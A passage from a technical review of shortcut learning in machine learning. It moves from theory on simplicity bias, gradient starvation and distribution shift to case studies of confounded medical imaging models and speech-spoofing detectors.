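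It is less clear how long the preference lasts. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias only describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. Their own two features are also both linear, and so equally simple. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of exceptions constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR, though it does not forget the shortcut.

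Li and colleagues saw a similar sequence with handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut for their category. The network learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit itself only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches weakened it. Their theory also predicts that training on all examples at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. However, it assumes that the network has already formed separate subnetworks for the two.

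*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the shortcut to come first, using a tangent-kernel approximation:

$$\beta_S(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_C$$

Here β_S and β_C are the strengths of the shortcut and core feature in the input, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. Puli and colleagues' linear data satisfy the condition by a wide margin. The condition's left side combines how strong a feature is with how well it predicts the label, as aμ does in Hermann and colleagues' theory. The condition concerns only early training.

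The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on the shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained a three-layer network on data with a complicated core feature that fully determined the label and a simpler shortcut that only correlated with it. The network relied heavily on the shortcut when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Training with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, made it use the core feature more and raised its test accuracy. But switching to Adam is not a general solution, since Puli and colleagues used it for their standard models on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

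### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature early can slow the learning of another. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this explanation, called gradient starvation, in 2021. With log-loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. So once the shortcut has given most examples a margin of 5, they contribute about 1/75 as much to the gradient for learning the stable feature as they did at the start.

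The exceptions still have a factor close to 1, because the shortcut misclassifies them. If one example in ten is an exception, the exceptions' combined gradient soon exceeds that of the other examples. Starvation can therefore delay learning of the stable feature, but it can block it altogether only if exceptions are very rare or the model can fit them another way, such as by using noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar's second phase works in much the same way, and their proof for it requires exceptions to become rare.

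Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which uses the penalty λf(X)². Puli and colleagues, who count it among the margin-control losses, found that it raised accuracy on the reversed linear data from below chance to 100 per cent, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8 to 80.5 per cent.

However, the linear result does not confirm the starvation theory. According to Puli and colleagues, the theory's derivation assumes that any two training examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them column by column and adding the products gives almost zero. In the linear data, that sum is about 101, apart from noise, for two examples with the same label and shortcut. Starvation may still occur where the assumption holds, but on these data, equal margins rather than the starvation theory explain why the penalty works.

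### Regression on a treatment and a confounder

Puli and colleagues' theorem requires separable data, meaning that some linear model classifies every training example correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also study classification with a label that is never random, and the starvation argument depends on the shape of the log-loss. A regression of recovery time on dose and severity has none of these properties, because the outcome varies between patients with the same dose and severity, and squared error has a minimum at finite weights.

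Even squared error acts as a margin-control loss. For a label of ±1, it equals (1 − m)², where m is the margin, so it penalises margins above 1 as well as below. On Puli and colleagues' 1,000 examples with 300 columns, the only least-squares solution with zero error puts a weight of 1 on C and 0 on everything else, so changing the loss is enough to remove the failure.

This protection disappears when there are more columns than examples. Suppose the linear data had 10,000 columns instead of 300. Many sets of weights would fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero would find the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. On average, the shortcut would contribute about 0.70 to the size of each output and the stable feature only about 0.04, and noise would make up the rest, so the model would misclassify almost every new exception.

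*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) develops a theory for this case. It measures reliance by keeping an example's shortcut and replacing its core features with those of an unrelated example. If the model's output still covaries with the original outcome, the model must be using the shortcut. When there are more examples than columns, the reliance of ordinary least squares is zero on average, however strongly the shortcut correlates with the core features.

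They then consider a random-features model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. With far more parameters than examples, its predictions are almost the same as those of ridge regression on the original inputs, even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. With d core columns, d shortcut columns and n examples, the implicit penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{implicit}} = \frac{2d}{n} \times \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

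where μ₁ measures the linear part of the hidden units' response and μ̃ the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part makes each training example similar mainly to itself, so the network can fit that example's remaining error separately. The linear part no longer has to fit the data fully and shrinks as it would under an explicit penalty. Overparameterisation thus brings back the ridge bias even when nobody has added a penalty.

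In simulations with d = 400 and n = 2,000, hidden units with an S-shaped response produced an implicit penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut, while nearly linear units produced a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Fully trained two-layer networks also relied on the shortcut at close to zero penalty, both on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks where the background was the shortcut. The theory does not cover those networks because it keeps the first layer fixed and leaves out feature learning.

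Availability has a counterpart in this regression too, because a shortcut is easy to learn if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when the background pixels of an image tend to vary together. When Bombari and Mondelli spread the variation in the boat and truck backgrounds more evenly across directions, the model relied on the backgrounds less. They also prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. In that case, tuning the penalty on data from the same source will not lead a developer to the model that ignores the shortcut.

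Dose and exact severity are both core features in this framework, so with plenty of patients least squares still gives the ward label no weight on average, regardless of how the label is scaled. This is not guaranteed for a large network trained on the same patients' full records or scans, even with squared error. If the outcome is whether each patient recovers, training with log-loss can also favor large margins again. The hospital's table is not separable, because some patients in every cell recover and others do not. But with more columns than patients, a linear model can nearly always classify the whole training sample correctly, even though no feature determines who recovers.

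## Which changes of distribution turn reliance into failure

Whether relying on the ward label causes errors depends on which arrow in the causal graph changes, and by how much. Relying on it does no harm while the hospital stays as it was. If doctors start choosing doses at random, the label becomes more useful as a sign of severity, because the dose no longer reveals how ill a patient is. If the hospital starts filling beds in order of arrival, relying on the label produces errors.

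### The linear example after a change

The linear example had a treatment T = 0.8C + noise, an outcome Y = T + 2C + noise, and two equally noisy readings of the confounder: C\*, the official record, and S, the non-causal feature. The best predictor is T + 2E[C | inputs]. Because T, C\* and S are related only through C, Bayes' rule splits what they reveal about C into separate factors:

$$P(C \mid T, C^*, S) \propto P(C)\,P(T \mid C)\,P(C^* \mid C)\,P(S \mid C)$$

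Training fixes these factors at their values in the training data. If one of them later changes, the model's estimate of C is no longer the best, unless the change concerns an input the model does not use. How the outcome depends on T and C can also change, which affects every model.

The table gives the excess squared error of four predictors, all of which keep their training coefficients. T and S keep their variances when they no longer depend on C.

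| What changes | T | T, C* | T, C*, S | T, exact C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0 |
| S no longer follows C | 1.44 | 0.59 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Doctors assign T at random | 6.56 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 6.56 | 1.45 | 2.58 | 0 |
| The average of C rises from 0 to 2 | 3.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C's effect on Y falls from 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding S to the model triples the error when S is no longer correlated with C, but halves it when doctors randomise the treatment. Without S, the model gives T a coefficient of 1.66, of which 0.66 is there because T carries information about C. With S, that part is only 0.41, so the model's error rises less when randomisation removes that information.

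S also helps when the new hospital differs only in having sicker patients. A model with noisy inputs pulls its estimate of C towards the old average of 0. On average, the estimate falls 15 per cent short of the true value with T and C\* as inputs, and 9 per cent short when S is added.

Exact knowledge of C protects against all these changes except the last. If a new therapy halves the effect of severity, all four models have an excess error of 1, but they tie only at halving. If the effect falls to a quarter of its original size, the model with exact C does worst, with an excess error of 2.25, and the model with T alone does best, with 1.53, because it relied on severity least.

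Most real changes are partial. Suppose S = kC + noise after the change, where k was 1 in training and the variance of S stays the same. The excess error of the model with all three inputs is then

$$1.75 - 1.38\,k$$

This stays below the 0.59 of the model without S as long as k is above 0.84. A smaller change removes the advantage here than for the model that received only the ward label, which did better than one that ignored the ward until about half the learned gap had gone. This is because the model here also has a second reading of C, which it gave less weight because it had S. If doctors also randomise the treatment, using S is better than leaving it out as long as k is above 0.60.

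### When adding a covariate helps

Diagnosis gives a similar pair of cases, with the arrow between target and input reversed. A disease Y affects a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and so does a third variable, such as body mass index. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) find that whether a model should receive the third variable depends on how that variable is related to the disease.

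If it causes the disease, it is a confounder C of disease and measurement. High body mass, for instance, can thicken the wall of the heart. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y \mid X, C) \propto P(X \mid Y, C)\,P(Y \mid C)$$

and neither factor changes when the model moves to a population with a different distribution of body mass. A model that receives both X and C therefore stays correct. A model that receives only X has averaged over the old population's body mass, so its predictions generally go out of date.

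If the third variable is related to the disease only through some other common cause, it is a potential shortcut S. Blaas and colleagues then assume that the link between S and Y can change while the prevalence of the disease stays the same. The corresponding formula is

$$P(Y \mid X, S) \propto P(X \mid Y, S)\,P(Y)\,P(S \mid Y)$$

The last factor is the one that changes. In this setting, including S can make a model less robust than leaving it out.

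In one of the simulations of the first setting, a high value of X indicated disease in one group of patients and a low value indicated it in the other. The second group made up 40 per cent of the training population. When its share rose above 80 per cent, the model without access to group membership did worse than random guessing, while the model with access performed as well as before. In another simulation, the disease affected the measurement much more strongly than the group affected the disease, and including group membership made almost no difference. So failure requires a change in the relevant arrow, but its size also depends on how much the model relied on that arrow.

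Blaas and colleagues note that many published models for electrocardiograms and chest X-rays leave out age, sex and body mass without explaining why. A developer who leaves these out to avoid shortcuts may be discarding the variable that would have kept the model correct. Blaas and colleagues also point out that assuming constant prevalence is often unrealistic in medicine, since an older population has more heart disease.

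### How strong the confounding has to be

The linear example assumes a noisy record of the confounder. The strength of the confounding matters differently when the model can read the confounder almost exactly. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* varies this strength in a simulation of video and sound with eight events and eight colours. An event has its own colour with probability ρ, and otherwise the simulator draws one of the eight at random.

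The researchers trained a network for 3,000 steps at each value of ρ, then tested it on data where colour was independent of the event. The squared error on this test was 0.0013 when ρ was 0.5, 0.0021 at 0.9 and 0.0026 at 0.95. At ρ = 1 it was 0.18, about 70 times the value at 0.95. The error under training conditions was about 0.001 at every ρ, so it could not be used to identify the network that failed.

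A separate set of runs varied the length of training. The table gives the error after colour and event became independent:

| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training removes the shortcut only if the data contain exceptions, and the number of exceptions the network has trained on then seems to matter more than their share of the data. Each step uses 256 examples, so 400 steps at ρ = 0.99 include about 900 exceptions, and the error is 0.052. The same number of steps at ρ = 0.95 includes about 4,500 exceptions, and the error is 0.0099. Two of the runs, at ρ = 0.80 and ρ = 0.95, include about 67,000 exceptions each, and their errors are close, at 0.0018 and 0.0012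 respectively.

Puli and colleagues' linear classifier kept failing even after long training, but it saw the same examples repeatedly and could fit the exceptions using their noise. Here a simulator generates the training batches, so the network probably had no small fixed set of exceptions to memorise.

The predictor fails only on the confounded classes, as in the runs that tied colour to only half of the events, so an average over all patients could hide a serious failure in one group. When every event had its own colour, rare events did slightly worse than common ones (0.127 against 0.117).

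A shortcut also has to carry enough information to replace the confounder. When eight events shared only two colours, colour could not identify the event, and the error after the change was 0.003, compared with 0.13 for eight colours. Several weak shortcuts did far less damage than perfect ones. With three colour-like features, the error was 0.16 when each determined the event and 0.004 when each predicted it 80 per cent of the time.

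These thresholds apply when the network's input shows the event clearly. When the record of the confounder is noisy, the best predictor gives S some weight at any strength of confounding above zero, and more training does not remove that weight. A hospital with careful records and a few misplaced patients on each ward resembles the simulation, while one with careless records resembles the linear example.

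### A benchmark where using everything wins

Many researchers have concluded from results like these that a model should use only the causes of its target. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this advice on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data about people, including predicting income, diabetes, hospital readmission and voting. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, so a model could be trained on some and tested on another. For diabetes, the domains were people of different races.

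The researchers drew on published studies to sort each task's features. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target and those where influence runs in both directions. For diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, while obesity was arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

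Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. The loss of accuracy in moving to a new domain was significantly smaller with all the features on seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features on only one, where the causal model predicted the more common answer for everybody. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

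To check that the result did not depend on how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. None did significantly better in the new domain than the full set, except for a few in the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill that the question tests, which is plainly a cause of the answer, so they do not support the advice to keep causes and drop everything else.

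The comparison between the full set and the causal set is lopsided, though, because the causal set leaves out useful information as well as shortcuts. It had 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. On seven tasks, the causal features predicted the target so poorly that models using them often gave the more common answer for nearly everyone. Comparing the full set with the arguably causal set is fairer, and on 15 of the 16 tasks the two sets' losses of accuracy in the new domain were indistinguishable.

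### Why the theory did not apply

According to the theory behind the advice, a model based on the causes of the outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error over all interventions on the features, however large, if the features include every cause and the outcome's mechanism stays the same. Nastl and Hardt accept this but doubt that ordinary tabular data meets these conditions. In their simulations, as in earlier work, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

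Causal effects can also vary between places. Smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. This resembles the last row of the table for the linear example, where even knowing the confounder exactly gives no protection.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest a reason why predictors that use all features could do best. If each domain is a reweighting of the others, with no kind of example absent, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs, as when a new state has more old people but old people there are like those elsewhere. It can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome or on an unrecorded confounder. For example, in a group where 60 per cent have a disease, the best guess is that a person has it. If the same group in another domain has twice as many healthy people and the same number of sick ones, the best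 guess is that a person is healthy.

Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call hidden confounding shift. They suppose that an unrecorded confounder affects both the inputs and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between domains. State economic policy, for example, might affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The relations between the confounder, the inputs and the outcome stay the same in every domain, but because nobody observes the confounder, the inputs, the outcome and the observed relation between them can all change at once.

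Under this kind of change, a non-causal feature can help by acting as a proxy for the missing confounder. In the fifth row of the table, where the average of C rises and every arrow stays the same, the excess error is 0.94 without S and 0.51 with it. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, adding more proxies also reduced the error in new environments. In their reversed regression, giving the model summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, recovered the correct upward slope, because the averages carry some information about the confounder's level.

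The argument holds only if the link between the confounder and its proxies stays the same in every environment. This assumption fails when a hospital changes how it assigns beds, and it is hard to test because the confounder is missing from the data.

Reddy and colleagues also derive a stronger result, that a model should learn relations specific to each environment. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. With X for the inputs and E for the environment, the general rule is

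$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Y \mid E) + I(X;E) - I(X;E \mid Y)$$

They argue that the last two terms cancel under hidden confounding shift, so only the information within environments matters. For inputs that cause the outcome, they reason that conditioning on Y opens a path between X and E, so it cannot reduce the information X carries about E. But an open path does not determine how much information X carries. Suppose the hospitals in the linear example differ in their average C. Then T carries some information about which hospital a patient is in, but it adds almost nothing once Y is known, because Y reflects C far more closely. The terms do not cancel in this case, so the result holds only in special cases. The simpler point about proxies does not depend on this result.

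Their evidence for hidden confounding in real data is indirect. On eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used, they estimated how much the inputs, the outcome and the relations between them vary across domains, and every estimate was above zero. Other changes, such as a state revising its food stamp eligibility rules, could produce the same pattern. Some of the estimates also cannot be right. For seven datasets, the estimated information that the domain adds about the outcome, once the inputs are known, is between 1.9 and 2.1, but a yes-or-no outcome holds at most 1 bit.

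Gradient-boosted decision trees averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy in new domains with causal features, 76.7 with arguably causal features and 77.0 with all features. A standard neural network averaged 69.7, 73.8 and 73.3. Nearly all the gain over causal features alone came from features that might be causes. The remaining features added 0.3 percentage points for the trees and subtracted 0.5 for the network.

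### What would reconcile the two results

The colour and sound simulations remove the link between S and C completely, by design. The benchmark's domains are groups of people and may differ mainly in who belongs to them, which is a different kind of shift and has its own row in the table. In the linear example, T is the only recorded cause, because C\* is a measurement and affects nothing. In the sicker hospital, a model restricted to causes has an excess error of 3.51, compared with 0.51 for a model that uses everything, and its error has also grown more. If the link between S and C is broken instead, the model restricted to causes does better, with an excess error of 1.44 compared with 1.75.

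On this reading, both findings are correct for the changes they examined, and neither supports a general rule for choosing features. The reading is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it on the benchmark, which would require measuring whether the links between shortcuts and confounders changed between domains. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods help. These are predicting pneumonia deaths, as described earlier, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical records system, which alters how features relate to patients. In both tasks, it is possible to identify which causal arrow changed.

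A developer with data from the new setting can sometimes check directly. Blaas and colleagues outline a way to do this for diagnostic models, using a public collection of electrocardiograms. Without such data, the developer has to judge which causal arrows are likely to change. In the linear example, leaving S out adds 0.22 to the error if nothing changes, while keeping it adds 1.16 if S loses its link to the confounder. If those are the only two possibilities, S is worth using when the chance of losing that link is below about 16 per cent.

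### Whether scale removes the problem

Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more varied training data will make this question matter less. The case for scale is strongest where models fail because they saw too few exceptions to the shortcut in training. A shortcut that holds in 99 per cent of cases leaves 10 exceptions in a thousand records and 10 million in a billion, and the experiments with colour and sound suggest that the number of exceptions matters, rather than their proportion.

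Training on more varied sources also helps. Suppose a developer pools data from two equally large hospitals, and S follows C only in the first. A linear model fitted to both gives S a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.74 when fitted to the first hospital alone. Its excess error in the second hospital is 0.62, compared with 1.75 for the model fitted only to the first. In the first hospital, the error rises from 0.37 to 0.52 because the pooled model makes less use of S, which is useful there.

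The objection to pooling is that it produces an average, which suits only a population with the same mix. When the confounder is missing from the data, the model averages over it with weights that depend on which places supplied the records. Adding records from the hospital where the model will run does not fix this if the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. If it can, it could give S the right weight in each hospital, with errors of 0.37 and 0.59. A large network may be able to identify the hospital from traces in the records, such as a form's layout, which is an advantage over a small model. It still would not have learned the right weight for a third hospital that differs from both.

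Variety among the data sources also has to affect the right causal arrow. In the pooled example, the coefficient of T is 1.63, still far from the true effect of 1, because both hospitals prescribe in the same way. If every source has the same perfect confounding, a larger network does not help, as the experiment with up to 1.1 million parameters showed. Scale should therefore remove shortcuts that result from limited data, but it cannot help a model learn a distinction that is absent from all the data.

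Another argument for scale applies only to models trained on text. Such text includes explanations of confounding and many statements about cause and effect, so a language model might learn to reason about interventions without performing any. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested six language models on 1,360 scenarios and counted how often each answered a question about an intervention as if it were about a correlation. The rate was 17.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, the newest of the six.

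This looks like steady improvement within one company's models, but other results make the trend less clear. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest rate, 0.9 per cent, although it is much older than GPT-5.2. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 15.1 per cent with the original prompts and 3.8 per cent in a later run with different ones, so wording can matter as much as several years of development. The newer OpenAI models were also harder to correct. When Chang and Geng asked the models again about their errors, with feedback only on the outcome, GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered in 91 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 24 per cent, although the GPT-5.2 figure comes from only 50 cases.

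Chang and Geng also prove that, in passively recorded data, a reward based only on a treatment and an outcome cannot distinguish a real effect from confounding, since either can produce the same association. Another theorem in their paper states that if a system sets the treatment itself, independently of the confounder, its data show what happens under intervention. Training in which a model acts and observes the results could therefore provide evidence that no amount of passively recorded data contains, but only about the variables the model can set.

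A model can answer questions about described scenarios correctly and still rely on shortcuts in its own predictions. Testing for this reliance requires changing the shortcut alone, which is difficult with a large pretrained system. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* attempts such a test with MMAudio, a 2025 model that generates sound for silent video. Removing the colour from 24 real videos changed the main type of sound in 62 per cent of trials, rotating the colours changed it in 54 per cent, and changing the brightness by 2 per cent changed it in 22 per cent. But random noise of the same magnitude as the two colour edits changed the sound about as often or more often, in 60 and 65 per cent of trials. The experiment showed that the model was sensitive to changes that should not affect the sound, but could not establish that it was using colour as a shortcut.

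## Evidence from deployed and realistic systems

A model may do worse at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut, or because the new hospital has blurrier images or defines the disease differently. To show that a shortcut was responsible, a study has to change the link between the shortcut feature and the outcome, keep other things as steady as possible, and check whether the errors change as they would if the model relied on the shortcut. Researchers have tried this with X-rays, speech detectors and robots, but not every attempt succeeded.

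### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, 572 of which showed a fracture. The data also included five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority.

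Nobody is choosing a dose here, but otherwise the structure is like that of the ward example. An elderly patient who has just fallen is more likely to have a fracture, and the hospital may also send that patient to a different department with a different scanner. The patient's clinical risk is then the confounder, and the traces that the scanner leaves in the image are a shortcut feature. (The paper calls the scanner itself a confounding variable.)

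The researchers first trained separate models to predict fracture and each of the 19 other variables from the X-ray, and every model did better than chance. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the 19 variables were also associated with fracture, so a fracture model could have used them, but these results do not show that it did.

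To find out, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets. They kept all 207 fracture images from the test data and chose about as many images without fractures. For each fracture case, they computed how much every patient without a fracture differed from it across the chosen variables, and picked the closest one they had not already used. The same image-only model then scored each set:

| Patients without fractures matched on | AUC |
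|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Every row uses the same fracture images, so the model's scores for them don't change. The AUC fell because the model gave similarly high scores to patients who had no fracture but resembled the fracture patients in other ways. A change of hospital cannot explain the drop, since every image came from the same test data.

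The result does not show that using these variables was wrong. Age is a real risk factor for fractures, and a model working without a doctor might reasonably use it. If we tested recovery models on patients matched for dose and severity, a model that used only the ward label would fall to chance, but so would one that used dose and exact severity correctly, because matching removes all the information in the matched variables. Matching also cannot show how much each of several correlated variables contributed to a model's performance. For example, matching on patients' symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners.

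A doctor using the model can count the same evidence twice. A radiologist who knows that a patient is old and has fallen might add this to the model's score without realising that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model fitted to both together. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, and double counting can distort the predicted probabilities much more than the ranking.

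Their model also had little chance of detecting a fracture, because they shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten summary numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the scanner was far more available than the fracture line.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched patients. They had fewer variables to match on, so an unrecorded shortcut could remain, but it would have to separate fractures from non-fractures almost perfectly to produce that score. Gale and colleagues had cropped each image to the hip joint, kept a much higher resolution, used more carefully checked labels and trained on more fractures. Any of these differences might have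 prevented the model from relying on shortcuts, but the comparison does not show which did.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Based on radiology reports, 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Part of this difference arose because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

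A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as networks trained at each place alone. The lower AUC in Indiana therefore does not by itself show that a shortcut failed at a new hospital.

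The pooled AUC is higher because most of the pairs it compares can be ranked correctly by recognising the hospital. Going by the prevalences, nearly three quarters of the pairs consist of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and an unaffected patient from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the networks trained only at Mount Sinai (0.756) or only at the NIH (0.725), so its drop in performance there does not show that pooling did any harm. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, so all these figures are uncertain.

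A second experiment gives much better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Five per cent of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how these cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
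| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Strengthening the link between hospital and disease in either direction raised the internal score and lowered the external one. The training sets had the same size, hospitals and overall prevalence, which suggests that the networks used the hospital's identity. The differences within the Indiana column are less certain than they appear, because the 95 per cent intervals for the best and worst external results overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

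A separate network identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, much like the watermark in Bellamy and colleagues' example. Blanking out the token would not have removed all the clues, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence.

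The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1 per cent) than emergency patients (32.8 per cent).

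### COVID-19 and the limits of external testing

Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from an online repository that had gathered them largely from scientific publications, and their negative images came from the NIH.

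The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on images from outside it.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same gap. So did the original networks after the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The relabelling result made it less likely that the gap arose simply because the two datasets defined the task differently.

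The researchers then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a network to make negative images resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and edges.

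Such methods suggest candidate shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two by editing X-rays. First, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the predicted odds about 700-fold, more than nearly all random patches did.

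These edits show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, at least in the images tested, but not how much each contributed to the networks' accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for less than half of that accuracy, because half was lost at the new hospitals and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that still work there. For example, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. The estimate is rough, because some of the lost half could have come from genuine signs that look different on other equipment.

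A model can pass an external test and still depend on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

### Later medical work

The three hospital studies show that the failure can happen with real records, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in current medical systems. Their networks are old and small by today's standards (the one Zech and colleagues used had about 7 million parameters), and none of the studies tested a product in clinical use.

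Some later work checks the data, rather than the model, for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses "shortcut detectives", models that each test for one kind of difference between positive and negative images. If a detective can separate the two classes, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can miss shortcuts that no detective tests for, and finding a shortcut in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it.

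*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) treats shortcut learning as an unsolved problem. It cites earlier studies to note that the problem is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. The paper contributes software that standardises X-rays and selects images for manual review before model training.

Brain-scan experiments in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* and by Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that newer models are still vulnerable to shortcut learning. In both studies, the researchers created the imbalance in the training data themselves, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary medical datasets lead to shortcut learning.

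### Silence as a sign of fake speech

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) studies detectors that distinguish real from synthetic speech. The system that produces a recording determines whether it is fake and often how much silence comes before the first word. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark, these silences differ enough between real and fake recordings to help tell them apart. The silences are a shortcut because another speech generator or a simple edit could produce different ones.

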